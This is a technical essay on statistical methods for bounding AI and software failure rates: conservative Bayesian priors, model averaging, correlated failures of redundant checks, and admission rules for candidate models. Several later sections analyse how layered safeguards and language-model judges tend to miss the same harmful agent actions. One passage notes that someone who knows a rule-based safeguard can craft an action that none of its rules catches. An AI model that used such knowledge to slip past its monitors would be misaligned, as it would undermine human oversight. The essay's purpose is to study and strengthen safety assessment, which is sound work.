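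A prior with only two possible failure rates matters because the evaluator's stated beliefs don't rule it out, even if nobody holds it. Any reader who shares those beliefs and accepts that the tests are independent should be at least 94% confident, whatever the rest of their prior is.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on θ. For the same ε and b, the formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

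| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Tests without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 |

A classical significance test, which uses no prior, would require 2,995 tests. Whether the conservative method requires more than that depends on how much the evaluator can justify before testing.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this result for self-driving cars that also allows for failures during testing. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated by classical methods that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. An evaluator who is already 90% confident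 that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The constraint can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the test. If we assume only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000, it could still be exactly 1 in 10,000, and no number of passes will rule that out in favor of a lower rate.

### Each question has its own worst prior

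The two-point prior above is the worst one for confidence in the limit b. If the regulator asks for the expected failure rate instead, the worst prior changes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extend the earlier work on cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They warn that no prior is worst for every question, and that using the worst prior for one question to answer another makes the AI system look safer than it should.

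For the expected failure rate, the worst prior still puts probability θ on ε, but the rest goes on a point that depends on the number of tests. Very high failure rates would raise the expectation most, but 3,000 passes make them too improbable to contribute much. In the worked example, the worst point is about 0.00053, which gives an expected failure rate of 1.93 in 10,000. An evaluator who reused the prior with its upper point at 0.001 would report 1.57 in 10,000.

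The opposite mistake is much worse. A prior with all its weight on 0.0001 and 0.00053 gives no probability to rates above 0.001. An evaluator who used it would report 100% confidence that the rate is within the limit, when only 94% is justified.

The bound for a question is the most pessimistic answer that any allowed prior gives, so borrowing an allowed prior chosen for some other reason can't give a more pessimistic answer. A report on an AI system usually answers several questions, and each needs its own calculation.

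Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general method for many of these calculations. The evaluator divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. The worst prior then puts each interval's whole probability on one point, so the evaluator only has to search for one point per interval instead of searching over infinitely many priors. They fully solve the problem for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing.

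An evaluator with a uniform prior needs to see 4,602 successes in a row to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. A conservative evaluator keeps only three facts from that prior, namely the probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, or higher. This evaluator needs 46,861 successes. For the paper's other choices of interval and of m, the uniform prior still requires 4,602 successes, while the conservative requirement runs from about 39,000 to 52,000. So roughly nine tenths of the conservative evaluator's testing replaces assumptions about the prior's exact shape, which people often choose for mathematical convenience.

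A failure during testing can remove the guarantee entirely. If the evaluator has stated only that the failure rate is probably below some target, the worst prior can put all of that probability on a rate of exactly zero. A single failure rules out that rate, and the system may then be arbitrarily unreliable. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because a method can only use the beliefs it is given. The remedy is to add a justified belief, such as a floor on the failure rate. The studies of cars assume that no car can do better than one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Even with that floor, the conservative method needs many more miles after one fatality than the alternatives do. To support a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, classical statistics requires 243 million miles, a uniform prior 1.15 billion, and the conservative method with θ = 0.9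 3.88 billion.

### When the statistical model is wrong

The guarantee covers every prior in the class, but only for the statistical model and data that the evaluator used. If the tests aren't independent, the least confidence can be lower than the formula gives.

Salako and Zhao allow each outcome to depend on the one before. In their calculations, if there is any prior probability that failures tend to cluster, further passes eventually lower confidence in the software, unless it might be completely free of faults. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example gives clustering a probability of 1%. In the extreme case, the AI system either passes every test in a run or fails every one, so a run of 50,000 passes is as probable as a run of 50. But the hypothesis that the system is reliable and the tests are independent becomes less probable as the run grows, because even a failure rate of 1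 in 10,000 should have produced some failures in 50,000 tests. The least confidence peaks at about 96% after 6,000 tests and falls to 25% after 50,000.

Suspiciously good results should worry an evaluator. Salako and Zhao mention that such results can come from test cases that are easier than real use or from graders that miss failures. They also find that a few failures can leave an evaluator more confident than none would, because a mixture of passes and failures is evidence against this extreme kind of clustering.

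Missing detail in the data causes a different problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. Some logs record which kind of error occurred, and others record only that there was one. If there are no errors, evaluators with either kind of log need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence.

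After one error, an evaluator who knows the error's type and assumes that each type has a small minimum rate may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to recover 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an evaluator who ignores the types would require. If the evaluator can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number is enough, because under the worst prior a reliable monitor never makes this type of error, and one such error proves that the monitor isn't reliable.

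An evaluator with the poorer log can therefore apply the conservative method correctly and still be too optimistic. The paper's fix is to calculate the bound for every way the errors could divide between the two types and report the lowest. This is safe because, for any one prior, the confidence based on the error count alone is a weighted average of the confidences based on each possible division, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

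### Language-model agents

In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad review earlier applications to systems such as binary classifiers and self-driving cars, but none to language-model agents. The formula could be applied to these agents, since it needs only a failure rate, a prior constraint and a count of tests, though meeting its assumptions is harder than supplying these inputs.

Results from METR's tasks showed that repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. If an agent's attempts at a task always had the same outcome, 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks would count as 100 tests instead of 3,000. The least confidence in the worked example would then be 52%, barely above the 50% the evaluator started with.

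Evaluators also need evidence for the prior confidence θ. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The closest equivalent for an agent might be a permission system that blocks dangerous actions, but it would support a high θ only for the failures it can block.

Agents also change often, so evaluators need to know how far an old version's record counts as evidence about a new one. Zhao and colleagues calculate this for cars. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed for 95% confidence that it meets the safety target. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the evaluator is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more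 than the old version needed from scratch. It needs more because the evaluator's 90% prior confidence in meeting the safety target applied only to the old version, and 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is a weaker starting point.

### Averaging when some models give only a range

Under some candidate models, even unlimited data wouldn't give a single answer. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 tasks. The grader can't score 100 of the attempts, and 45 of the other 900 are failures. One candidate model assumes that ungraded attempts fail as often as graded ones, which gives a failure rate of 5%. A second makes no assumption about the ungraded attempts, so the rate could be anything from 4.5%, if they all succeeded, to 14.5%, if they all failed. (These figures ignore sampling error.) Economists call the first model point-identified and the second set-identified.

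Ordinary model averaging would need a single prior for what happened in the ungraded attempts, and more data of the same kind would never correct a bad choice. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, keep every possible prior for that part of the second model and average the resulting set of posteriors with the single posterior from the first. If w is the weight on the point-identified model, the possible values of the posterior mean are

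$$w \times \text{point estimate} + (1-w) \times [\text{lowest},\ \text{highest}]$$

With w = 0.6, the expected failure rate is between 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 4.8% and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 8.8%. When the first model is a special case of the second, as it is here, the method amounts to ε-contamination. The evaluator starts from the stronger assumption and lets a share 1 − w of the prior be distributed in any way the weaker assumption allows.

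The evaluator can also start from a conclusion and calculate the weight it requires. To claim an expected failure rate of at most 8%, the evaluator must give the first model a weight of at least 0.68, and readers can decide whether they would give it that much. Giacomini and colleagues do this with a standard economic model of interest-rate policy. They find that the conclusion that a monetary policy shock reduces output requires a prior probability above 0.28 that prices don't react to the shock immediately.

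The weak point is the weight w. The two models of the ungraded attempts make the same predictions about everything the evaluator can observe. Giacomini and colleagues prove that data never changes the weights of such models if they also share a prior for the observable part. They acknowledge that their method treats the two kinds of ignorance differently, allowing many priors inside a model but only one weight for it. An evaluator who let w run from 0.3 to 0.7 would report an expected rate between about 4.7% and 11.7%. Because that range is for an average over the models, the true rate could still be 14.5%.

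### Independence inside a bound

A bound on an expectation is the same for a set of distributions as for its convex hull, so the bound can't show whether the two checks are independent. The range from 0.082 to 0.178 also fits the single model of easy and hard faults, in which the checks tend to fail together. Publishing a range for each check doesn't help. With the same weights, each check's miss rate is between 0.22 and 0.38, and a reader who multiplied these would get 0.048 to 0.144, which is too low at both ends.

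The evaluator can impose independence between the two checks as a constraint. Suppose all they know is that each check misses between 10% and 50% of faults. Without independence, the probability that both checks miss a fault can range from 0, if they never miss the same fault, to 0.5, if they miss the same half. With independence, it is between 0.01 and 0.25, so the constraint halves the upper bound.

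Assuming independence also makes the calculation harder. Without that assumption, the evaluator solves a linear programme, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Distributions with independent checks don't form a convex set, so a search can stop at a solution that isn't the best. For example, suppose two independent checks each have a miss rate between 0.2 and 0.9, and the evaluator wants the highest probability that they give the same result. When both rates are 0.2, the probability is 0.68, and any small change allowed by the range lowers it. But the maximum is 0.82, when both rates are 0.9. This is easy to find for two checks, but the number of corners to examine doubles with each additional check.

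If independence holds within each candidate model, the evaluator can avoid this problem by building independence into the models and searching over priors for which model is true. The probability of a double miss is linear in those priors, so the problem is convex again, and the answer for miss rates between 10% and 50% is still 0.01 to 0.25. Conservative Bayesian inference does the same when it treats tests as independent at each failure rate and varies only the prior for the rate. The resulting bound doesn't show that it depends on independence, so the report has to state that assumption beside it.

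The difficulty returns if the evaluator also believes that the two miss rates are unrelated, so that learning one would reveal nothing about the other. Suppose each check's miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the rates are unrelated, the probability that both checks miss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the evaluator doesn't know how the rates are related, that probability could be as low as 0.05, when one rate is always 0.1 and the other 0.5, or as high as 0.13, when the two rates are always equal. In a footnote, Giacomini and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing that there is no dependence from not knowing what the dependence is. An evaluator should report 0.09 only with evidence that the rates are unrelated, and should otherwise report the range from 0.05 to 0.13.

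## What is gained by keeping the unknown model as a variable in the report?

A bound on an averaged probability can't show whether two checks are independent, because the evaluator has already summed over the models. A joint report leaves that sum undone. It gives a probability to every combination of an outcome and a value of the model indicator M:

$$P(x, m) = P(m)\, P(x \mid m)$$

For the two checks, with equal weights on the models, the whole report is this table:

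| What happens to a fault | M = 1 | M = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss it | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Only the test suite misses it | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Only the reviewer misses it | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Neither misses it | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is the model average. Dividing either of the other columns by its total gives that model's distribution, so the table contains everything that separate reports for each model would, plus the weights. A reader who prefers other weights can rescale the columns.

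Within each column the checks are independent, which statisticians call conditional independence given M. Since M is a random variable, the evaluator can use ordinary probability to state the guarantee that, with probability one, the true model makes the checks independent. A joint report doesn't need a separate note that mixtures of the models aren't candidates, as a credal set does, because M has only two values and the average isn't one of them.

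The evaluator can also express doubt about the guarantee. Suppose they add the model in which half of all faults are hard and the checks tend to fail together, give it a weight of 0.2, and give the other two models 0.4 each. The probability that the true model makes the checks independent is now 0.8. The model average for the next fault hasn't changed, since the new model's distribution equals the average of the other two. The average probability of a double miss is 0.13 whether the probability of independence is 1, 0.8 or 0.

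Separating the results by M also undoes the reversal in which a helpful safeguard seemed to do harm.

### Where the dependence comes from

Let A be 1 if the test suite misses a fault and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the reviewer. The law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid M)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[A \mid M],\, E[B \mid M])$$

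The first part is the average covariance within the models. The second is the covariance of the two miss rates across the models. With the original two models, the first part is zero. The two checks have the same miss rate in each model, so the second part is the variance of that rate, 0.04. In the single model with easy and hard faults, the covariance is also 0.04, but all of it is within the model.

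Both parts can be present if faults also vary in difficulty within each model. Suppose each check misses 0% of easy faults and 20% of hard ones in model 1, and 30% and 70% in model 2. If half the faults are hard, the average miss rates are still 0.1 and 0.5. The covariance is 0.01 within model 1 and 0.04 within model 2, for an average of 0.025. The part between the models is still 0.04. The probability that both checks miss a fault is now 0.09 + 0.065 = 0.155. Finding out which model is true would remove the 0.04 but not the dependence within that model. Publishing the two parts separately therefore shows how much of the dependence comes from not knowing M.

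### What one miss teaches

As before, a miss by the test suite raises the probability of model 2 to 0.83 and the reviewer's expected miss rate to 0.43. For a developer who already knows that model 2 is true, the test suite's miss leaves the reviewer's miss rate at 0.5.

The model average also gives 0.43 for the same fault (0.13 / 0.30), but it can't give a figure for the next fault, because that depends on whether M has the same value for all faults. If it does, a miss on this fault raises the test suite's chance of missing the next one to 0.43 as well. If faults instead vary in difficulty, a miss on this one doesn't make the next any less likely to be easy, so the chance stays at 0.30.

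A table with "easy" and "hard" in place of M = 1 and M = 2 would contain the same eight probabilities. A joint report therefore has to state that M has the same value for every fault it covers.

The distinction matters even to someone who can't learn anything before acting. The probability of no double miss over 100 faults is ½ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. A reader who uses the average over the models, 0.13, and treats the faults as independent gets 0.87¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million.

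### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician who regarded probabilities purely as degrees of belief, showed that an unknown rate appears even in the beliefs of someone who never mentions one. A sequence of results is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many misses it contains and not on their order. If the sequence could continue forever, his theorem gives the probability of k misses followed by n − k catches as

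$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, dF(\theta)$$

This is a model average with weights given by F. Each value of θ is a candidate model in which the check misses faults independently at rate θ. For the test suite, F puts half its weight on θ = 0.1 and half on θ = 0.5. Cozman points out that mixing preserves exchangeability but not independence.

The theorem applies only if the sequence can be extended without limit and remain exchangeable. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but drawing red first rules out red second, so their covariance is negative. No average over θ can produce this, because the covariance between two results would equal the variance of θ, which is never negative.

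Cozman extends the idea to two sequences, which here are the results of the two checks. Suppose the evaluator thinks the results equally probable after someone shuffles the test suite's results among the faults and, separately, shuffles the reviewer's. For sequences without end, it follows that the evaluator's beliefs are an average of models in which each check has a fixed miss rate and the checks are independent. Two faults are enough to show how the shuffling test works:

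| Result | Two models with independent checks | One model with easy and hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss the first fault and neither misses the second | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| The test suite misses only the first fault and the reviewer only the second | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Shuffling the reviewer's results turns one row into the other. An evaluator who suspects that some faults are hard for both checks to catch should consider the first row more probable and should therefore not claim independence.

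The guarantee then becomes a claim about observable frequencies. With probability one, the long-run share of faults that both checks miss equals the product of their long-run miss rates. This holds in both original models, and therefore in their average over whole sequences of faults, but it fails in the model with easy and hard faults. So the average loses independence when published for one fault, but an average over endless sequences would keep it as a claim about frequencies.

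### Software versions that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. They hoped the versions would then fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions picked at random fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability that both fail is

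$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where p is the average failure rate of one version. Independence on average therefore requires every input to be equally difficult. Their illustration is a pair of coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, the chance of two tails is 0.26, where independence would give 0.25.

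The gap can be large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty in which versions fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average and no more than 10% of versions fail on any one input. A majority vote among five versions then cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with 5 under independence. If there are inputs on which more than half of all versions would fail, adding versions can eventually make the vote less reliable.

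The formula is the law of total covariance with the input in place of M. But the input changes at every run, so, as with easy and hard faults, it isn't safe to multiply the versions' failure rates, even after measuring each one. In the two-check example too, the checks are independent inside a model only if the faults that are hard for one check don't also tend to be hard for the other, and an evaluator needs evidence for that.

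Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, let the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The variance term in the original model then becomes a covariance, and the probability that both versions fail is p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and both versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The formula is hard to use because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* remarks of the original version, everything depends on a variance term that engineers can rarely estimate.

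Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where the result doesn't depend on difficulty. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system, A, runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system, B, is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

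Let p_A be the chance that A fails when needed and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The shutdown then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is fixed across all demands, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on this one. Given p_A and p_B, the chance that both systems fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

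Any remaining dependence comes from the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some shared fault makes both systems useless. The probability of failure is then at most about

$$C + P_A \times P_B$$

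where P_A and P_B are the assessor's averaged values. This is a small joint report, in which M says whether a shared fault exists. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. If P_A is 10⁻⁴ and P_B is 10⁻², the product is only 10⁻⁶, so the shared fault accounts for ten elevenths of the bound. A follow-up, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treats the dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a problem still to be solved.

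### Language models that check one another

AI developers make a similar bet when they rely on several layers of safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to it. When ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together. An evaluator who gives 99% weight to independence and 1% to the layers always failing together should put the risk at about 0.001, ten million times the figure for independence.

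In measurements of real layers, the answer depends on what the layers are. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One layer was a set of fixed rules and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
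|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges have a covariance of about 0.04, which happens to be the same as in the two-check example. The rules and the judge look close to independent, though no attacker was trying to beat both. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

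Choosing language models from different developers has a limited effect on the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two language models both accept the same false claim, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors came from the product of the two models' error rates, which is the overlap expected if their errors were independent, and greater diversity does not reduce that part.

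The problem may worsen as language models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In one dataset, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Covariances describe only pairs, so they don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three checks each miss half of all faults and every pair is independent. All three might miss a quarter of the faults together, or none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit in general and finds signs of it in practice. All 67 language models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample,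 but Chen takes the excess as a sign of a common cause that pairwise statistics miss. In a joint report, such a cause could have its own value of M.

Results can remain dependent even after the evaluator conditions on a plausible common cause. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli then grouped the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much 100 people had disagreed about each, and calculated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges were independent within each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with ten levels. In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the dependence between judges, depending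 on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. An evaluator who claims independence given M therefore has to test that claim within each model.

Assuming that failures are independent can make a system look less reliable than it is. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider agents that are safe only if every layer works. In such agents, failures that tend to coincide make fewer runs unsafe than the same number of scattered failures. Similarly, the probability that neither of the two checks misses a fault is 0.53, but would be 0.49 if they were independent.

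### What the joint report costs

A joint report needs weights on the models. The guarantee of independence doesn't depend on these weights, but almost all the figures do. With a weight of 0.9 on model 1, the covariance falls from 0.04 to 0.014, and one miss by the test suite raises the probability of model 2 only to 0.36. Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, complain that analysts rarely discuss the prior weights on their models. Here the trial results can't correct a poor choice of weights, because they fit both models equally well.

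A reader who has to act before anyone knows M must also sum it out, and then can no longer use the independence. For a single decision that depends only on the next fault, the joint report gives the same 0.13 as the model average, so the extra columns don't help.

The most serious problem is that none of the listed models may be true. Suppose the checks are independent and each really misses 30% of faults. M then has no true value, but the weight still settles on model 2, as it did for the bettor whose two candidates left out the true chance. After 100 typical faults, the odds favor model 2 by more than a million to one, and the report gives a double miss a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.09.

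Kamary and colleagues propose replacing M with a share α. They treat each observation as a fresh draw from one of the models and estimate what share comes from each. With the 30% miss rates, the estimated share for model 1 would settle at about 0.46, and the probability of a double miss at about 0.14. That probability is closer to the truth, but the fresh draws make the checks dependent, so the guarantee that the evaluator wanted to report no longer holds. The method's advantage is that a share far from both 0 and 1 indicates that neither model fits on its own, whereas the joint report would have shown near-certainty in model 2.

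## Which models belong in the set?

A per-model guarantee covers only the models in the set. Adding a model can only reduce the number of claims that hold in every model. An evaluator with a narrow set can therefore make strong claims, but they may be false of the real AI system. If the set is very wide, the remaining claims are true but give little information.

Much can depend on a single model, as the two checks show. In a third model, each check misses half of real faults, as in model 2, but both always miss the same ones, so the probability that both miss a real fault is 0.5.

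| Claim | True in models 1 and 2? | True in models 1, 2 and 3? | True in every possible distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks miss faults independently | Yes | No | No |
| A double miss has a probability of at most 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Each check misses at most half of faults | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double misses are no more common than misses by the test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last claim follows from the laws of probability, so a developer learns nothing about the checks from it.

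Model 3 fits the trial results as well as the other two, because all three make the same predictions about planted faults and differ only about real ones. Giving it a tiny weight doesn't restore the guarantee, because the checks would then very probably be independent, but they still wouldn't be independent in every model.

### Cut-offs on fit

The simplest admission rule compares how well the models predicted the data. If L_m is the probability that model m gave to the data, and L_max is the highest such probability in the set, the evaluator keeps model m when

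$$L_m \ge \frac{L_{\max}}{c}$$

In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, Corani and Antonucci (2012) use c = 10,000 for models that sort cases into classes. They count only the probability that a model gave to the correct classes, because a model can describe the data well overall and still classify badly.

With this cut-off, the trial results remove none of the three models, but a few real faults could. Three faults in a row that both checks miss would remove model 1. A single fault that only the reviewer catches would remove model 3, because model 3 gives that result a probability of zero. The four growth curves fitted to METR's data would all stay, because their scores implied odds of at most about 400 to 1.

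The rule becomes stricter as data accumulates. A model that gives each outcome 1% less probability than the best model will fall below the cut-off after about 920 outcomes. That is reasonable if one model is exactly true, but if they are all approximations, the evaluator will discard models that predict almost as well as the best one.

### Predictors that score alike

The rule for a Rashomon set uses the average loss per case, so a slightly worse model can stay in however much data arrives. (The name comes from a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.) The members are predictors, such as formulas that forecast from a task's features whether an AI system will fail at it. The set is

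$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \varepsilon\}$$

where F is the class of predictors under consideration, L̂(f) is the average loss of predictor f on the data, and f̂ is the best predictor in F. According to Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the tolerance ε typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%.

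In practice, evaluators find only part of this set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the full set from the "empirical Rashomon set", which contains only the predictors that a particular training procedure produced. Earlier searches also stayed within one class of predictor, a restriction that *CASHomon Sets* (2026) removes. A claim could hold for every predictor the search found and fail for one it missed. Searching directly for a counterexample is safer, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that find the extreme values of a property over a Rashomon set without listing its members.

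Models that score alike on a test can behave very differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. On the standard test, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on these images.

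Their epidemic example shows why more data of the same kind may not help. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate only this difference from early case counts. Growth is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 1.2 and D = 1. In the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second. Epidemiologists narrow the set with outside evidence, such as how long patients shed the virus. An evaluator who can't use planted faults to tell models 1, 2 and 3 apart likewise needs evidence about real faults.

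Many near-equal predictors can still agree about most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 scoring systems that predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia will return. The systems weighted the facts about a person quite differently, yet two picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 did so for nearly 70%. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this much agreement. By their formula, if 78 predictors each misjudge 30% of people, two picked at random might agree only 57% of the time.

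Singh and Castillo suggest that their other requirements may have helped. They admitted only predictors whose error rates were similar across groups and whose scores never rose when a prisoner made progress. An evaluator with good reasons for such requirements can narrow the set without relying on fit. But they tested on later releases from the same prison system, which is a smaller change than pixelating images.

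Which language models belong in the set may depend on their size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds diverge and then slowly converge again, while those of smaller models never reconverge.

### A range of weights

Instead of excluding models, an evaluator can keep them all and vary their prior weights, as in robust Bayesian analysis. Credal model averaging does this for the weights in a model average. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, tried it on the burrows of Alpine marmots. They divided part of an Italian valley into 9,429 squares and predicted which squares had burrows from six features, such as altitude and slope. Each of the 64 subsets of features gives one candidate model. In the simplest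 version, a model with k features has prior probability

$$P(m) = \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{6-k}$$

where θ, the chance that any given feature belongs in the model, can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. If the more probable answer for a square is the same for every θ, the method returns that answer. If it changes with θ, the square is prior-dependent and the method returns both answers.

Between 2% and 8% of squares were prior-dependent. On those, ordinary model averaging with θ = 0.5 was right about 60% of the time, compared with over 90% on the rest. Only 4.6% of squares had burrows, so always answering "no burrow" would be right 95% of the time, which makes the 90% less impressive. But Corani and Antonucci found a similar drop in accuracy across 40 data sets, from 83% to 52%, when they required only that every model have a prior weight of at least 0.01.

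Corani and Mignatti also asked three experts how likely each feature was to matter. For slope, one answered 0.50, another 0.70–0.95 and the third 0.05–0.10. A range of 0.05–0.95 covers all three opinions. Using only its midpoint, 0.50, would have hidden the disagreement and suggested that the experts thought the chances were even.

The ranges stop short of 0 and 1 because a prior weight of zero stays zero under any Bayesian update. Leaving a model out of the set has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

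### A rule that rarely drops the true model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose an admission rule for a safeguard that blocks an AI agent's action if any plausible model of the world makes harm too likely. Rank the candidate models by their current probabilities, so that p₁ is the highest. The rule keeps the nth model if

$$p_n \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)$$

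where α is a number between 0 and 1. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true model. They prove that if α < δP(i\*), the true model stays in the set at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, however long data collection lasts. The data don't have to be independent.

The proof uses the fact that the true model's probability rarely falls far. When the data come from the true model, the reciprocal of its probability doesn't increase on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's probability never falls below δP(i\*), which is more than α. The sum in the rule is at most 1, so a model with a probability above α always passes.

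While the true model is in the set, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. This harm bound holds for every action at every moment, with the same overall probability of at least 1 − δ. Harm can still occur, because the bound limits only its probability. The argument also works for claims that can be true in every model but false in their average, such as independence. If the checks are independent in every model that the rule keeps, they are independent in the true model unless the rule has dropped it.

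Nobody knows which model is true, so P(i\*) is unknown, and the evaluator has to use the smallest prior weight among the models the guarantee should cover. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on models 1, 2 and 3, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, say 0.004. Two double misses in a row lower the probability of model 1 to 0.0008, which removes it from the set. The highest probability of a double miss among the remaining models is 0.5, from model 3. If only the test suite misses the next fault, model 3 is removed too, and the evaluator can report that the checks are independent and that a double miss has a probability of 0.25.

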